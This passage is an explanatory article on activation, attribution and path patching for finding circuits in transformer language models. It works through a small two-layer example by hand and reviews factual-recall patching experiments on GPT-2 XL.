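# Activation Patching, Attribution Patching and Path Patching in Circuit Analysis

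## What patching changes inside a language model

Activation patching, attribution patching and path patching are methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. In all three, a researcher takes two inputs that differ in one detail, copies an internal value from one run of the network into the other, and measures or estimates how much the output changes. Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

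### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. A fixed function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

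Between the tokens and the logits, the model keeps one vector for each token position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, the vector has 768 numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, added to another for its position. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part takes the current vector as input and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is only the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

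Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, and an output matrix converts the average into the head's output, which is added to the residual stream at the query's position. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values and output matrix determine what information it moves. A researcher can therefore patch a query to redirect the head, or patch a value to change what the head copies while its attention weights stay the same.

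The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The intermediate numbers are its neurons. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits.

### Why a sum gives a graph

A toy model has only two attention heads, A in its first layer and B in its second. Its embedding is e, and the heads output a and b. The input to B is e + a, and the model computes its logits from e + a + b. Because a appears in both sums, an experimenter can replace it in one but not the other. If a′ replaces a only in the input to B, then B outputs b′ and the logits come from e + a + b′. If a′ replaces a everywhere, they come from e + a′ + b′. If each layer overwrote the vector instead of adding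 to it, a would not remain as a separate term that could be replaced.

This lets researchers draw the model as a graph. A node is a component treated as a unit, such as head A. An edge is the direct contribution of one node's output to another node's input, such as the term a in B's sum. A path is a chain of edges. Strictly, it runs from input to output, but many papers also use the word for a chain between two components. In this example, head A has two routes to the logits, one direct and one through B. A circuit is a subset of nodes or edges that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Some definitions are stricter. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), for example, requires the subset to be a subgraph connected from prompt to logits.

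Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. *APP* (2025) notes that nodes may be whole attention heads, whole MLPs, or single query, key and value activations. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced path patching to language models, treated each head at each token position as a separate node. Even a graph of whole heads has many edges. In GPT-2 small, every head feeds every head in every later layer, which gives 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads each, or 9,504 edges, not counting edges to or from MLPs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the total for the model on the order of 10,000, and treating queries, keys and values as separate inputs roughly triples it.

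Layer normalisation complicates this picture because it rescales the sum before each component takes its input, by a factor that depends on the whole sum. The edges still exist, but the effect of changing one term depends somewhat on the size of the others. A more serious worry is that heads and neurons may not be the right pieces. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into heads and neurons, since a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. A circuit made of heads may therefore describe one task accurately but still be a poor guide to what those heads do in other tasks.

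### Two prompts and one number

Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with "Mary". This is the clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour being studied. The counterfactual prompt, which many papers call the corrupted prompt, is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", and its right completion is "John". The two prompts match token for token except at the third name, so every value in one run has a counterpart in the other. Before the third name, the two runs are identical because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so swapping values there changes nothing.

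Patching does not reveal the components that handle what the two prompts share. Both prompts are in English, both should be followed by a name, and both have John first and Mary second in the opening clause. The components that handle these facts compute much the same thing in both runs, so patching them changes little, however necessary they are. Finding them requires a different pair of prompts. Setting an activation to zero, an older technique known as ablation, has the opposite fault because it removes everything the activation carries.

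Researchers measure the behaviour with a single number, the metric, which here is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model favours the clean answer. A component that raises both logits equally does not change it. Because the final residual stream is a sum, each component's contribution adds to the logit difference, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. The logit difference from a single pair of sentences can be misleading. Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1, when the whole logit difference was about 3. Researchers can cancel the bias by also running the pair with the clean and counterfactual sentences exchanged, then averaging the results.

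A replacement can go in either direction. Noising puts counterfactual values into the clean run. For example, the model processes the sentence in which John gives the bag, but one head's output comes from the run in which Mary gives it. If the logit difference falls, the original value was needed for the model's original behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into the counterfactual run, and a rise in the logit difference means that the clean value alone restored some of that behaviour.

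Noising and denoising the same component can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an invented circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron fully restores the completion, since the neuron's clean value already contains the results of everything before it. A researcher who only denoised would therefore miss the head. If a circuit instead has two heads and either would suffice, denoising either one restores the completion, but a researcher who only noised one head at a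 time would miss both, because the other head would still produce the completion.

Replacing many values at once tests a whole circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is replaced.

### Three questions about a replacement

Activation patching directly measures the effect of replacing a value inside the model. The experimenter substitutes the new value during a run, and the model recomputes everything that comes after it and produces a new logit difference. The measurement is exact for that value and that pair of prompts, but each further value needs another run.

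Attribution patching uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of activation patching with less computation. It multiplies the gradient of the metric with respect to each internal value by the amount patching would change that value to predict the change in the metric. One gradient calculation covers every value in the model. Nanda proposed using the technique to generate hypotheses, then testing the highest-ranked components with activation patching. The main risk is a false negative, because an important component that the estimate ranks as unimportant won't be tested.

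Ordinary activation patching lets the replacement value reach everything downstream. Path patching sends it only along chosen edges, while the other edges keep the value from the original input. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where this difference matters. Component A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B also amplifies A's signal. Patching whole components gives the same results for both arrangements, but patching the direct edge from A to the output distinguishes them, because that edge carries a signal only in the second.

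### Where the methods come from

The logic of patching predates transformers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) traces it to the philosopher David Lewis, who held in 1973 that one event depends causally on another if it would have happened with the other and would not have happened without it. Statisticians turned such counterfactuals into measurable quantities. A standard example comes from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). A drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also acts on the disease, which makes it a mediator of the drug's effect. To isolate aspirin's share of that effect, one would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. The resulting change in the disease is the indirect effect.

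This is rarely possible with patients, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, but it is routine with a neural network. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which brought the method to language models with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the nurse sentence and set one component to the value it took in the man sentence. This is activation patching, though they did not call it that. In GPT-2 small, on a set of pronoun sentences, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144.

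Pearl's algebra also explains when noising and denoising agree. Noising measures the indirect effect of changing from clean to counterfactual, and denoising measures the indirect effect of changing back. In a linear system the two effects have equal size and opposite sign, so either experiment is enough. Transformers are not linear, so the two experiments can disagree, as they do in the Nobel example.

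Path patching has a precursor in the same paper. Pearl considers a variable X that influences Z and W, where Z also influences W, and both Z and W influence the outcome Y. To measure only the effect that travels from X through Z and then W to Y, Pearl mixes old and new inputs, because holding Z or W fixed would block that path. Z receives the new X, W receives the new Z but the old X, and Y receives the new W but the old Z. Each variable on the path therefore passes on its new value along the path and its old value everywhere else. Wang and colleagues presented path patching, which uses attention heads in place of Pearl's variables, as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis.

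A separate line of work arrived at the same operation as a way to test hypotheses about what a location in a network holds. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) call it an interchange intervention and credit it to a 2020 paper by Geiger, Richardson and Potts. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that some location holds the sum of the first two. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, but insert at that location the value from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and any other total refutes it. This is a stricter test than asking whether the location matters, because the new output has to match a specific prediction, but it requires a hypothesis first. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later extended the definition to inserted values that themselves come from a run with an intervention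 in it, as b′ does in the two-head model.

Several communities worked in parallel and gave the same ideas different names. Some of this renaming happened before the ideas were applied to neural networks. Pearl's "natural" direct effect, for example, is the "pure" direct effect that Robins and Greenland had defined in 1992, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) records. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda add "resample ablation", which usually means noising. They advise against using the term "causal tracing" because some authors use it for denoising in general and others for one technique from 2022, in which Meng and colleagues made the second input by adding random noise to the embeddings of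 the first. Although it adds random noise, that technique is a form of denoising because it restores clean values to the damaged run.

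## Three measurements worked by hand on a small network

Activation patching, attribution patching and path patching can give three different results for the same component. A network with one input, two functions and one output is enough to show why.

### From an exact change to an estimate

Let a be the value of some activation in the clean run and a + d its value in the counterfactual run, so that d is the difference between them. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of that one activation, with the prompt and everything upstream fixed. Activation patching measures

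The effect of a patch is M(a + d) − M(a). Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the same quantity with Pearl's do-operator, which marks a value set by intervention. Papers differ over the sign. Barez and colleagues subtract the patched metric from the original one, so a positive score in their survey means the replacement lowered the metric. All effects in the worked example below are patched minus unpatched.

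The estimate comes from a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a smooth function near a point in terms of its derivatives there:

M(a + d) = M(a) + M′(a) · d + ½ M″(a) · d² + …

Here M′(a) is the slope of the metric at the clean value. Dropping every term after the slope and subtracting M(a) from both sides leaves

M(a + d) − M(a) ≈ M′(a) · d.

The right-hand side, the gradient times the difference, is the attribution patching estimate. Most activations are vectors. A head's output in GPT-2 small, for example, has 768 numbers, so the researcher multiplies the gradient and the difference entry by entry and adds up the products. The estimate is exact if the metric is linear between a and a + d. Otherwise, the error is the sum of the dropped terms. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimate by computing the largest of these terms, the one with M″.

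The gradient always comes from the run being patched. Kramár and colleagues patch counterfactual values into the clean run, so they take the gradient at the clean value. Nanda patches clean values into the counterfactual run, taking the gradient there and multiplying it by the clean value minus the counterfactual value.

For path patching along a single edge, from a sender to a receiver, the corresponding estimate is

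(change in the sender's output) · (gradient of the metric at the receiver's input).

The gradient at the receiver's input is enough because that input is a sum. Adding a small amount to any one term has the same effect as adding it to the total, so every edge into a receiver shares one gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used this in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* to score all the edges of a model with a single backward pass.

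This gradient must exclude any influence that doesn't pass through the receiver. Nanda suggests picturing a copy of the residual stream, made just before the receiver, and taking the gradient with respect to that copy. Only the receiver uses the copy, and everything else uses the original. For real transformers, Nanda's code treats the rescaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, so the receiver's input remains a simple sum.

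### One replacement, three answers

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a two-layer residual network as their running example. Each layer adds its output to its input, as in a transformer. With two simple functions in the layers, the whole network fits in four lines:

- f₀(x) = 2x
- h = f₀ + x
- f₁(h) = −2 · max(0, h − 1)
- y = h + f₁(h)

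The second function is 0 up to h = 1, then falls by 2 for each further unit of h. The metric is y. On the clean input, x = 0, every value in the network is 0. On the counterfactual input, x = 1, the values are f₀ = 2, h = 3, f₁ = −4 and y = −1.

To patch f₀, we keep x at 0 and change the output of f₀ from 0 to 2. Then h is 2, f₁ outputs −2, and y is 2 − 2 = 0. Since y was also 0 before the patch, activation patching measures no effect.

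Attribution patching uses the gradient of y with respect to f₀ at the clean values. A slight increase in f₀ raises h by the same amount. f₁ stays at zero because h is still well below 1, so y also rises by that amount and the gradient is 1. Multiplying it by the difference in f₀ between the two runs, which is 2, gives an estimate of +2.

Path patching measures the two routes separately. Patching the direct edge from f₀ to y puts the new value 2 into the final sum while f₁ still receives h = 0, so y = 2 and the effect is +2. Patching the edge from f₀ to f₁ makes f₁ receive h = 2 and output −2 while the final sum keeps the old value h = 0, so y = −2 and the effect is −2. The zero from activation patching is the sum of these two effects.

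The edge estimates show where attribution patching went wrong. On the direct edge, multiplying the change of 2 by the gradient of 1 gives +2, which is correct. On the edge into f₁, multiplying the same change by the gradient of 0 gives 0, but the true effect is −2. The gradient misses this effect because f₁ is flat at the clean point and starts to fall only partway to the replacement value.

Adding the second-order term wouldn't help here, because the stretch around h = 0 is perfectly flat and all the higher derivatives are also zero. Averaging the gradient over the whole move from 0 to 2 would work, because the gradient of y is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second. Real transformers use smooth functions, but some of these are nearly flat in places. Kramár and colleagues found the same failure in attention, where the softmax hardly responds to small changes once a weight is close to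 0 or 1.

### Reversing the direction

The result is different when the experimenter starts from x = 1 and restores f₀ to its clean value of 0. The input still contributes 1 to h, so h falls from 3 to 1, f₁ rises from −4 to 0, and y rises from −1 to 1. The effect measured by activation patching is +2.

This time the gradient estimate is correct. At h = 3, a unit increase in f₀ adds 1 to y directly and subtracts 2 through f₁, so the gradient is −1. Multiplying it by the difference of −2 gives +2. Path patching again finds two opposing effects, −2 by the direct route and +4 through f₁. Both edge estimates match these effects exactly because f₁ is linear between h = 3 and h = 1.

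| Measurement on f₀ | Start at x = 0, set f₀ to 2 | Start at x = 1, set f₀ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0 | +2 |
| Attribution patching | +2 | +2 |
| Direct edge, path patching | +2 | −2 |
| Direct edge, estimate | +2 | −2 |
| Edge into f₁, path patching | −2 | +4 |
| Edge into f₁, estimate | 0 | +4 |

Noising f₀ therefore has an effect of 0, while denoising it has an effect of 2. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on whatever bypasses it. In the small network, the interaction term is −2, and it arises because x bypasses f₀ by also going straight into h. When x is 0, the replacement moves h between 0 and 2, and f₁ responds only over the upper half of that range. When x is 1, the replacement moves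 h between 1 and 3, and f₁ responds over the whole range. The interaction term is zero if everything downstream is linear over the range the replacement covers.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured L9H9, a head in its tenth layer that copies a name into the answer in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their counterfactual prompts contained no repeated name. Restoring this head raised the logit difference by an average of 2.575 over 1,000 prompt pairs, more than restoring any other head did. Noising it lowered the logit difference by an average of only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281. Ranking heads by noising would put it twelfth.

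### What a zero can hide

f₀ affects y even though its measured effect is zero. It moves y by 2 along each of two routes, but in opposite directions, so the effects cancel. In a medical example from Pearl, a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects were the same size, a trial that only counted thromboses would show no difference, even though the pill was causing some cases and preventing others.

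For f₀, the cancellation also depends on the chosen inputs. With the clean input still at 0, a counterfactual input of 0.5 makes the replacement value 1, and the effect is +1. A counterfactual input of 1.5 makes it 3, and the effect is −1. The average effect over these two pairs is again zero, even though the replacement changes the output in both. Kramár and colleagues avoid this cancellation by taking the absolute value of the estimated effect for each prompt pair before averaging.

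It is sometimes reasonable to treat cancelling routes as unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider a layer whose output is roughly −x on every input in the dataset, which cancels the x that bypasses the layer. Patching either route alone has an effect, but patching both changes almost nothing. They accept leaving both routes out of an explanation as long as it makes no claim about other data. That reasoning doesn't justify treating f₀ as unimportant, because its effects cancel for one pair of inputs but not for nearby pairs.

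A zero can also appear without any cancellation, as it did for the early head in the Nobel example from Heimersheim and Nanda, where a neuron needed two words together. Suppose a component computes C = A × B, with A and B both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the counterfactual run. Restoring A alone gives 1 × 0 = 0, so denoising shows no effect. The gradient with respect to A equals B, which is also 0, so attribution patching shows no effect either. Splitting the effect by edges doesn't help, since neither input has an effect by itself. Nanda suggests patching in the variables that are already known and taking the gradient again. With B restored to 1, the gradient with respect to A becomes 1, and attribution patching gives A a nonzero effect.

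The same kind of dependence can stop route effects from adding up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero, because giving the drug while keeping aspirin at its untreated level of zero does nothing. If aspirin has no effect of its own, the indirect effect is also zero, because giving the aspirin without the drug does nothing. But the treatment works, so the total effect is not zero. In the small network the two routes did add up to the total, because the last step adds h and f₁.

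### What each method costs

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that with n prompts and k components, activation patching needs on the order of n × k forward passes, or runs of the model, while attribution patching needs a number proportional to n alone. For each prompt pair, attribution patching takes two forward passes, which record the clean and counterfactual values, and one backward pass. One backward pass is enough because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, works back from the metric to the input, calculating the gradient at every intermediate value.

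Nanda worked out how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. It has 48 layers with 25 heads each, or 1,200 in total, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching uses about as much as four, which is roughly 30,000 times less.

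Nanda concedes that this comparison is a little unfair to activation patching. A sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions at once, then patch individual positions only for the heads that mattered. The first step takes 1,200 passes, about 300 times as much compute as attribution patching. This shortcut helps less with neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion of them in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position as separate.

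Verification means testing the highest estimates with activation patching. In the small network, it would catch the mistaken estimate of +2 for f₀ when x starts at 0, but not the missed edge into f₁, because an estimate of zero puts that edge at the bottom of the list.

Measuring every edge exactly takes much more computation than measuring every component. Each edge joins a pair of components, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) derives this quadratic growth by expanding each layer's input back to the original input. In GPT-2 XL, the 1,200 heads alone have 705,000 edges between them, or about 2.1 million if the queries, keys and values of each receiver count separately. Path patching needs a forward pass for each edge. The estimates still need only two forward passes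 and a backward pass, followed by one dot product for each edge. Nanda computes these dot products as a single matrix product, multiplying the changes in all the senders by the gradients at all the receivers.

The number of complete paths grows faster still. The small network has four, since x can reach y directly, through f₀, through f₁, or through both. Each extra layer doubles the count, because every existing path can either go through the new layer or skip it. GPT-2 XL has 48 attention layers and 48 MLP layers, so even with each layer as a single node, it has 2⁹⁶ paths, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Researchers therefore choose a set of paths by other methods and use path patching to test them.

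### Which effects add up

Attribution estimates within one layer add up. Suppose that f₀ consists of two parallel components, p and q, which each output x. Starting from x = 0, each has a difference of 1 and a gradient of 1, so each scores +1, and together they make up the +2 for f₀. Similarly, the estimates for all the heads in an attention layer sum to the estimate for the layer, those for the neurons in an MLP sum to the estimate for the MLP, and those for one head's outputs at different positions sum to the estimate for the head. The estimates add up because none of the parts feeds into another and each estimate is proportional to the difference.

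This makes the estimates consistent with one another, but not necessarily correct. Patching either p or q alone does raise y by 1, but patching both leaves y unchanged, because together they push h past 1 and f₁ begins to subtract.

Adding estimates from different layers doesn't give their combined effect, even when each one is exact. When we start from x = 1, the estimate for f₀ is +2. The output of f₁ goes from −4 to 0 and has a gradient of 1, so its estimate is +4. The sum is +6, but restoring both components raises y by only 2. The +2 for f₀ already includes the +4 that travels through f₁, so the sum counts that change twice. Nanda gives the same warning about adding the estimates for a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8.

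Edge estimates avoid this double counting as long as the edges all leave the same sender or all enter the same receiver. The edges out of f₀ have estimates of −2 and +4, which sum to the +2 estimate for f₀ as a whole. The estimates for all the edges into f₁, including the one from x, sum to the estimate for replacing its entire input. In the run that starts from x = 1, f₀ contributes +4 and x contributes +2, for a total of +6. The true effect of replacing that input is +4, because f₁ is flat over the last part of the change.

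Exact effects have no such guarantee, even for components in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small. Noising those 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Noising all 144 at once lowered it by 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone. The 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is noised.

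An effect measured by patching one component at a time may therefore change when another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that single patches generally can't determine whether it does, and they propose a direct test. In the small network, replacing the output of f₁ with −4 in the clean run lowers y by 4. Patching f₀ alone to 2 doesn't show whether this replacement would have the same effect with f₀ at 2, because f₁ then recomputes its output. The test adds two runs with f₀ at 2. Holding f₁ at its clean value of 0 gives y = 2, and holding it at −4 gives y = −2. The difference is again 4, so in this case the effect is the same with f₀ at 2.

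Kadu and colleagues ran the same test on two connected heads in the GPT-2 small circuit. Changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and the change was also small in a repeat on 24 new prompts. They consider the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was unresolved. For this pair, though, a researcher could reuse the effect measured for the downstream head without much error. The totals for the 26 and 118 heads show that this is not safe to assume in general.

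## How the prompt pair and the metric change the results in factual recall

Patching a language model involves more choices than patching the small network. The experimenter has to choose the second prompt, the replacement value and the metric, and each choice affects which components appear important. Factual recall, in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", is a good test case because several groups have run much the same experiment on GPT-2 XL with different choices.

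### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. The model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves all the internal states.
2. The model processes the same prompt again, but the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
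3. The experimenter repeats the second run but restores the clean state at one token position in one layer. Everything after it recomputes. The effect of that state is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" compared with the second run.

The third run is then repeated for every position and layer. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% after noise was added. Restoring states in the late layers at the last token of the prompt had a large effect, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. Restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also had a large effect, which was unexpected. Restoring a single state at that token, in layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points according to the main text, although a figure in the appendix implies about 6.5.

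Restoring the output of one MLP or one attention layer did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and only 1.6 for attention. They also restored whole states while keeping that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values, so the restored state could act only through paths that bypass those MLPs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

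This describes an average, and individual prompts can differ. The important token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". As a further test, Meng and colleagues rewrote the weights of one middle MLP layer to insert new facts, and the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This result is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it seems, because they also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. If so, an edit can succeed in a layer that never held the original fact.

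### Another landmark instead of noise

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with a counterfactual prompt, replacing the subject with another that has the same number of tokens, as in "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. Token replacement gave a much weaker peak, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

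Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing because it produces embeddings that did not occur in training. Their evidence comes from sentences like the one about John and Mary, where certain heads at the end of the sentence copy whichever name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Exchanging the names kept this pattern but switched the names' roles, whereas noise split the attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. They then restored the earlier heads that direct this attention. On a scale where 1 is the clean logit difference, the score reached 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise.

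The noise peak may still be real, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim otherwise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave a more concentrated result than noise did. Token replacement barely detects the components that process what the two prompts have in common, which here is that both name a landmark and ask where it is. Noise can disrupt those components too, which may explain part of its larger peak.

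Researchers can use this selectivity to target particular parts of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda list several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, and pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that handle the language. To find what determines which attribute the model recalls, they suggest comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of". Adding noise does not give this control, and the results also depend on how much noise is added. When Meng and colleagues reduced it to one standard deviation, the model's answers changed too little for them to trace anything. But noise needs no matching prompt, so Zhang and Nanda keep it as a fallback.

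How much the two prompts differ also affects how closely noising and denoising agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by both methods. The rank correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, and 0.919 when they exchanged the names in the John and Mary sentences. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the correlation fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The choice between noising and denoising therefore matters less when the prompts are closely matched, but such a pair also reveals less of the mechanism. Noising with unrelated names ranks heads that detect the repeated name highly, whereas noising with exchanged names would have left them out.

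### How probability distorts an effect

Zhang and Nanda next patched MLPs at every token position and compared two metrics. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. So with noise and logit difference, the middle subject tokens had a larger total effect than the last subject token, the reverse of what Meng and colleagues had emphasised.

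The softmax explains how this can happen. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and the logit difference starts at −4, which gives the right answer a probability of 1.8%. If restoring each of two components adds 2 to the logit difference, restoring either one alone raises the probability to 11.9%, a gain of 10 percentage points. Restoring the other as well raises it to 50%, a further gain of 38 points. Probability therefore understates a component's effect when the logit difference is far from zero and exaggerates it when the difference is near zero.

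Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name in the John and Mary sentences. After Zhang and Nanda exchanged the names, the originally right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower threshold at −2.7 points. They missed one of the two heads because its effect was −2.2 points. With three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.05% and they missed both heads. The logit difference has no floor at zero, and they detected both heads with it in both experiments.

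Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason, but it has limits. It requires a specific wrong answer, which noise doesn't provide, so they took one from the matched prompt for the noise experiments. It also doesn't show whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell. They consider the KL divergence a reasonable alternative. It measures how far apart two probability distributions are across the whole vocabulary, including tokens unrelated to the task.

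### One layer or several

Restoring several layers together raises a similar problem. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, Zhang and Nanda compared the peak effect of restoring a window of MLP layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each of those layers alone. The window's peak was 1.40 times higher for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, around layer 15.

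Restoring a window of layers together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone, probably in part because the softmax is nonlinear and two small effects can combine into a large one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the window's effect is typically at least 20% larger than the sum across the metrics Zhang and Nanda tried. They suggest that restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from flowing between its layers, or that the layers jointly perform a step that none performs alone. In either case, the result describes the window as a whole, so a peak centred on layer 17 doesn't mean that layer 17 holds the fact.

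### What denoising and noising each miss

Causal tracing only denoises, so it can miss components that noising would find, as in the Nobel example. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, denoising tests whether a value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the value is necessary to maintain the behaviour. In the table, A and B feed a component C that determines the answer, and both A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run.

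| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising: restore A to 1 while B stays at 0 | C stays at 0, no effect | C rises to 1, behaviour restored |
| Noising: set A to 0 while B stays at 1 | C falls to 0, behaviour lost | C stays at 1, no effect |

The same holds for B. An AND can arise in a transformer when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR can arise when a backup head can take over from another.

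Recalling where the Space Needle is requires both the subject and the relation, "is in downtown", so the computation is something like an AND. Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject and leaves the relation clean, so restoring the subject alone can be enough to recover the answer. When Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects became somewhat smaller, which they attribute to the model losing some of its ability to read the relation. The effects still peaked at the last subject token.

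Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use both noising and denoising to tell the arrangements apart. They add a third arrangement, in which C is the sum of its inputs and both methods detect each input. An edge that only noising finds then belongs to an AND, an edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, and an edge that both find belongs to a sum. This sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the denoising search has a higher threshold, for instance, it will miss some edges from sums, and those edges will look like parts of an AND.

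Real heads don't always fit one of these types. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads that detect a repeated name and heads that push the model towards the wrong name both get higher scores from noising than from denoising. Only the heads that detect a repeated name behave like part of an AND with the heads that use their output.

### What to put in place of the original value

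Noising with a matched prompt is one of several ways to remove a component's original value. Zero ablation replaces the value with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation, in the strict sense, replaces it with the component's value on another prompt drawn at random from the same dataset.

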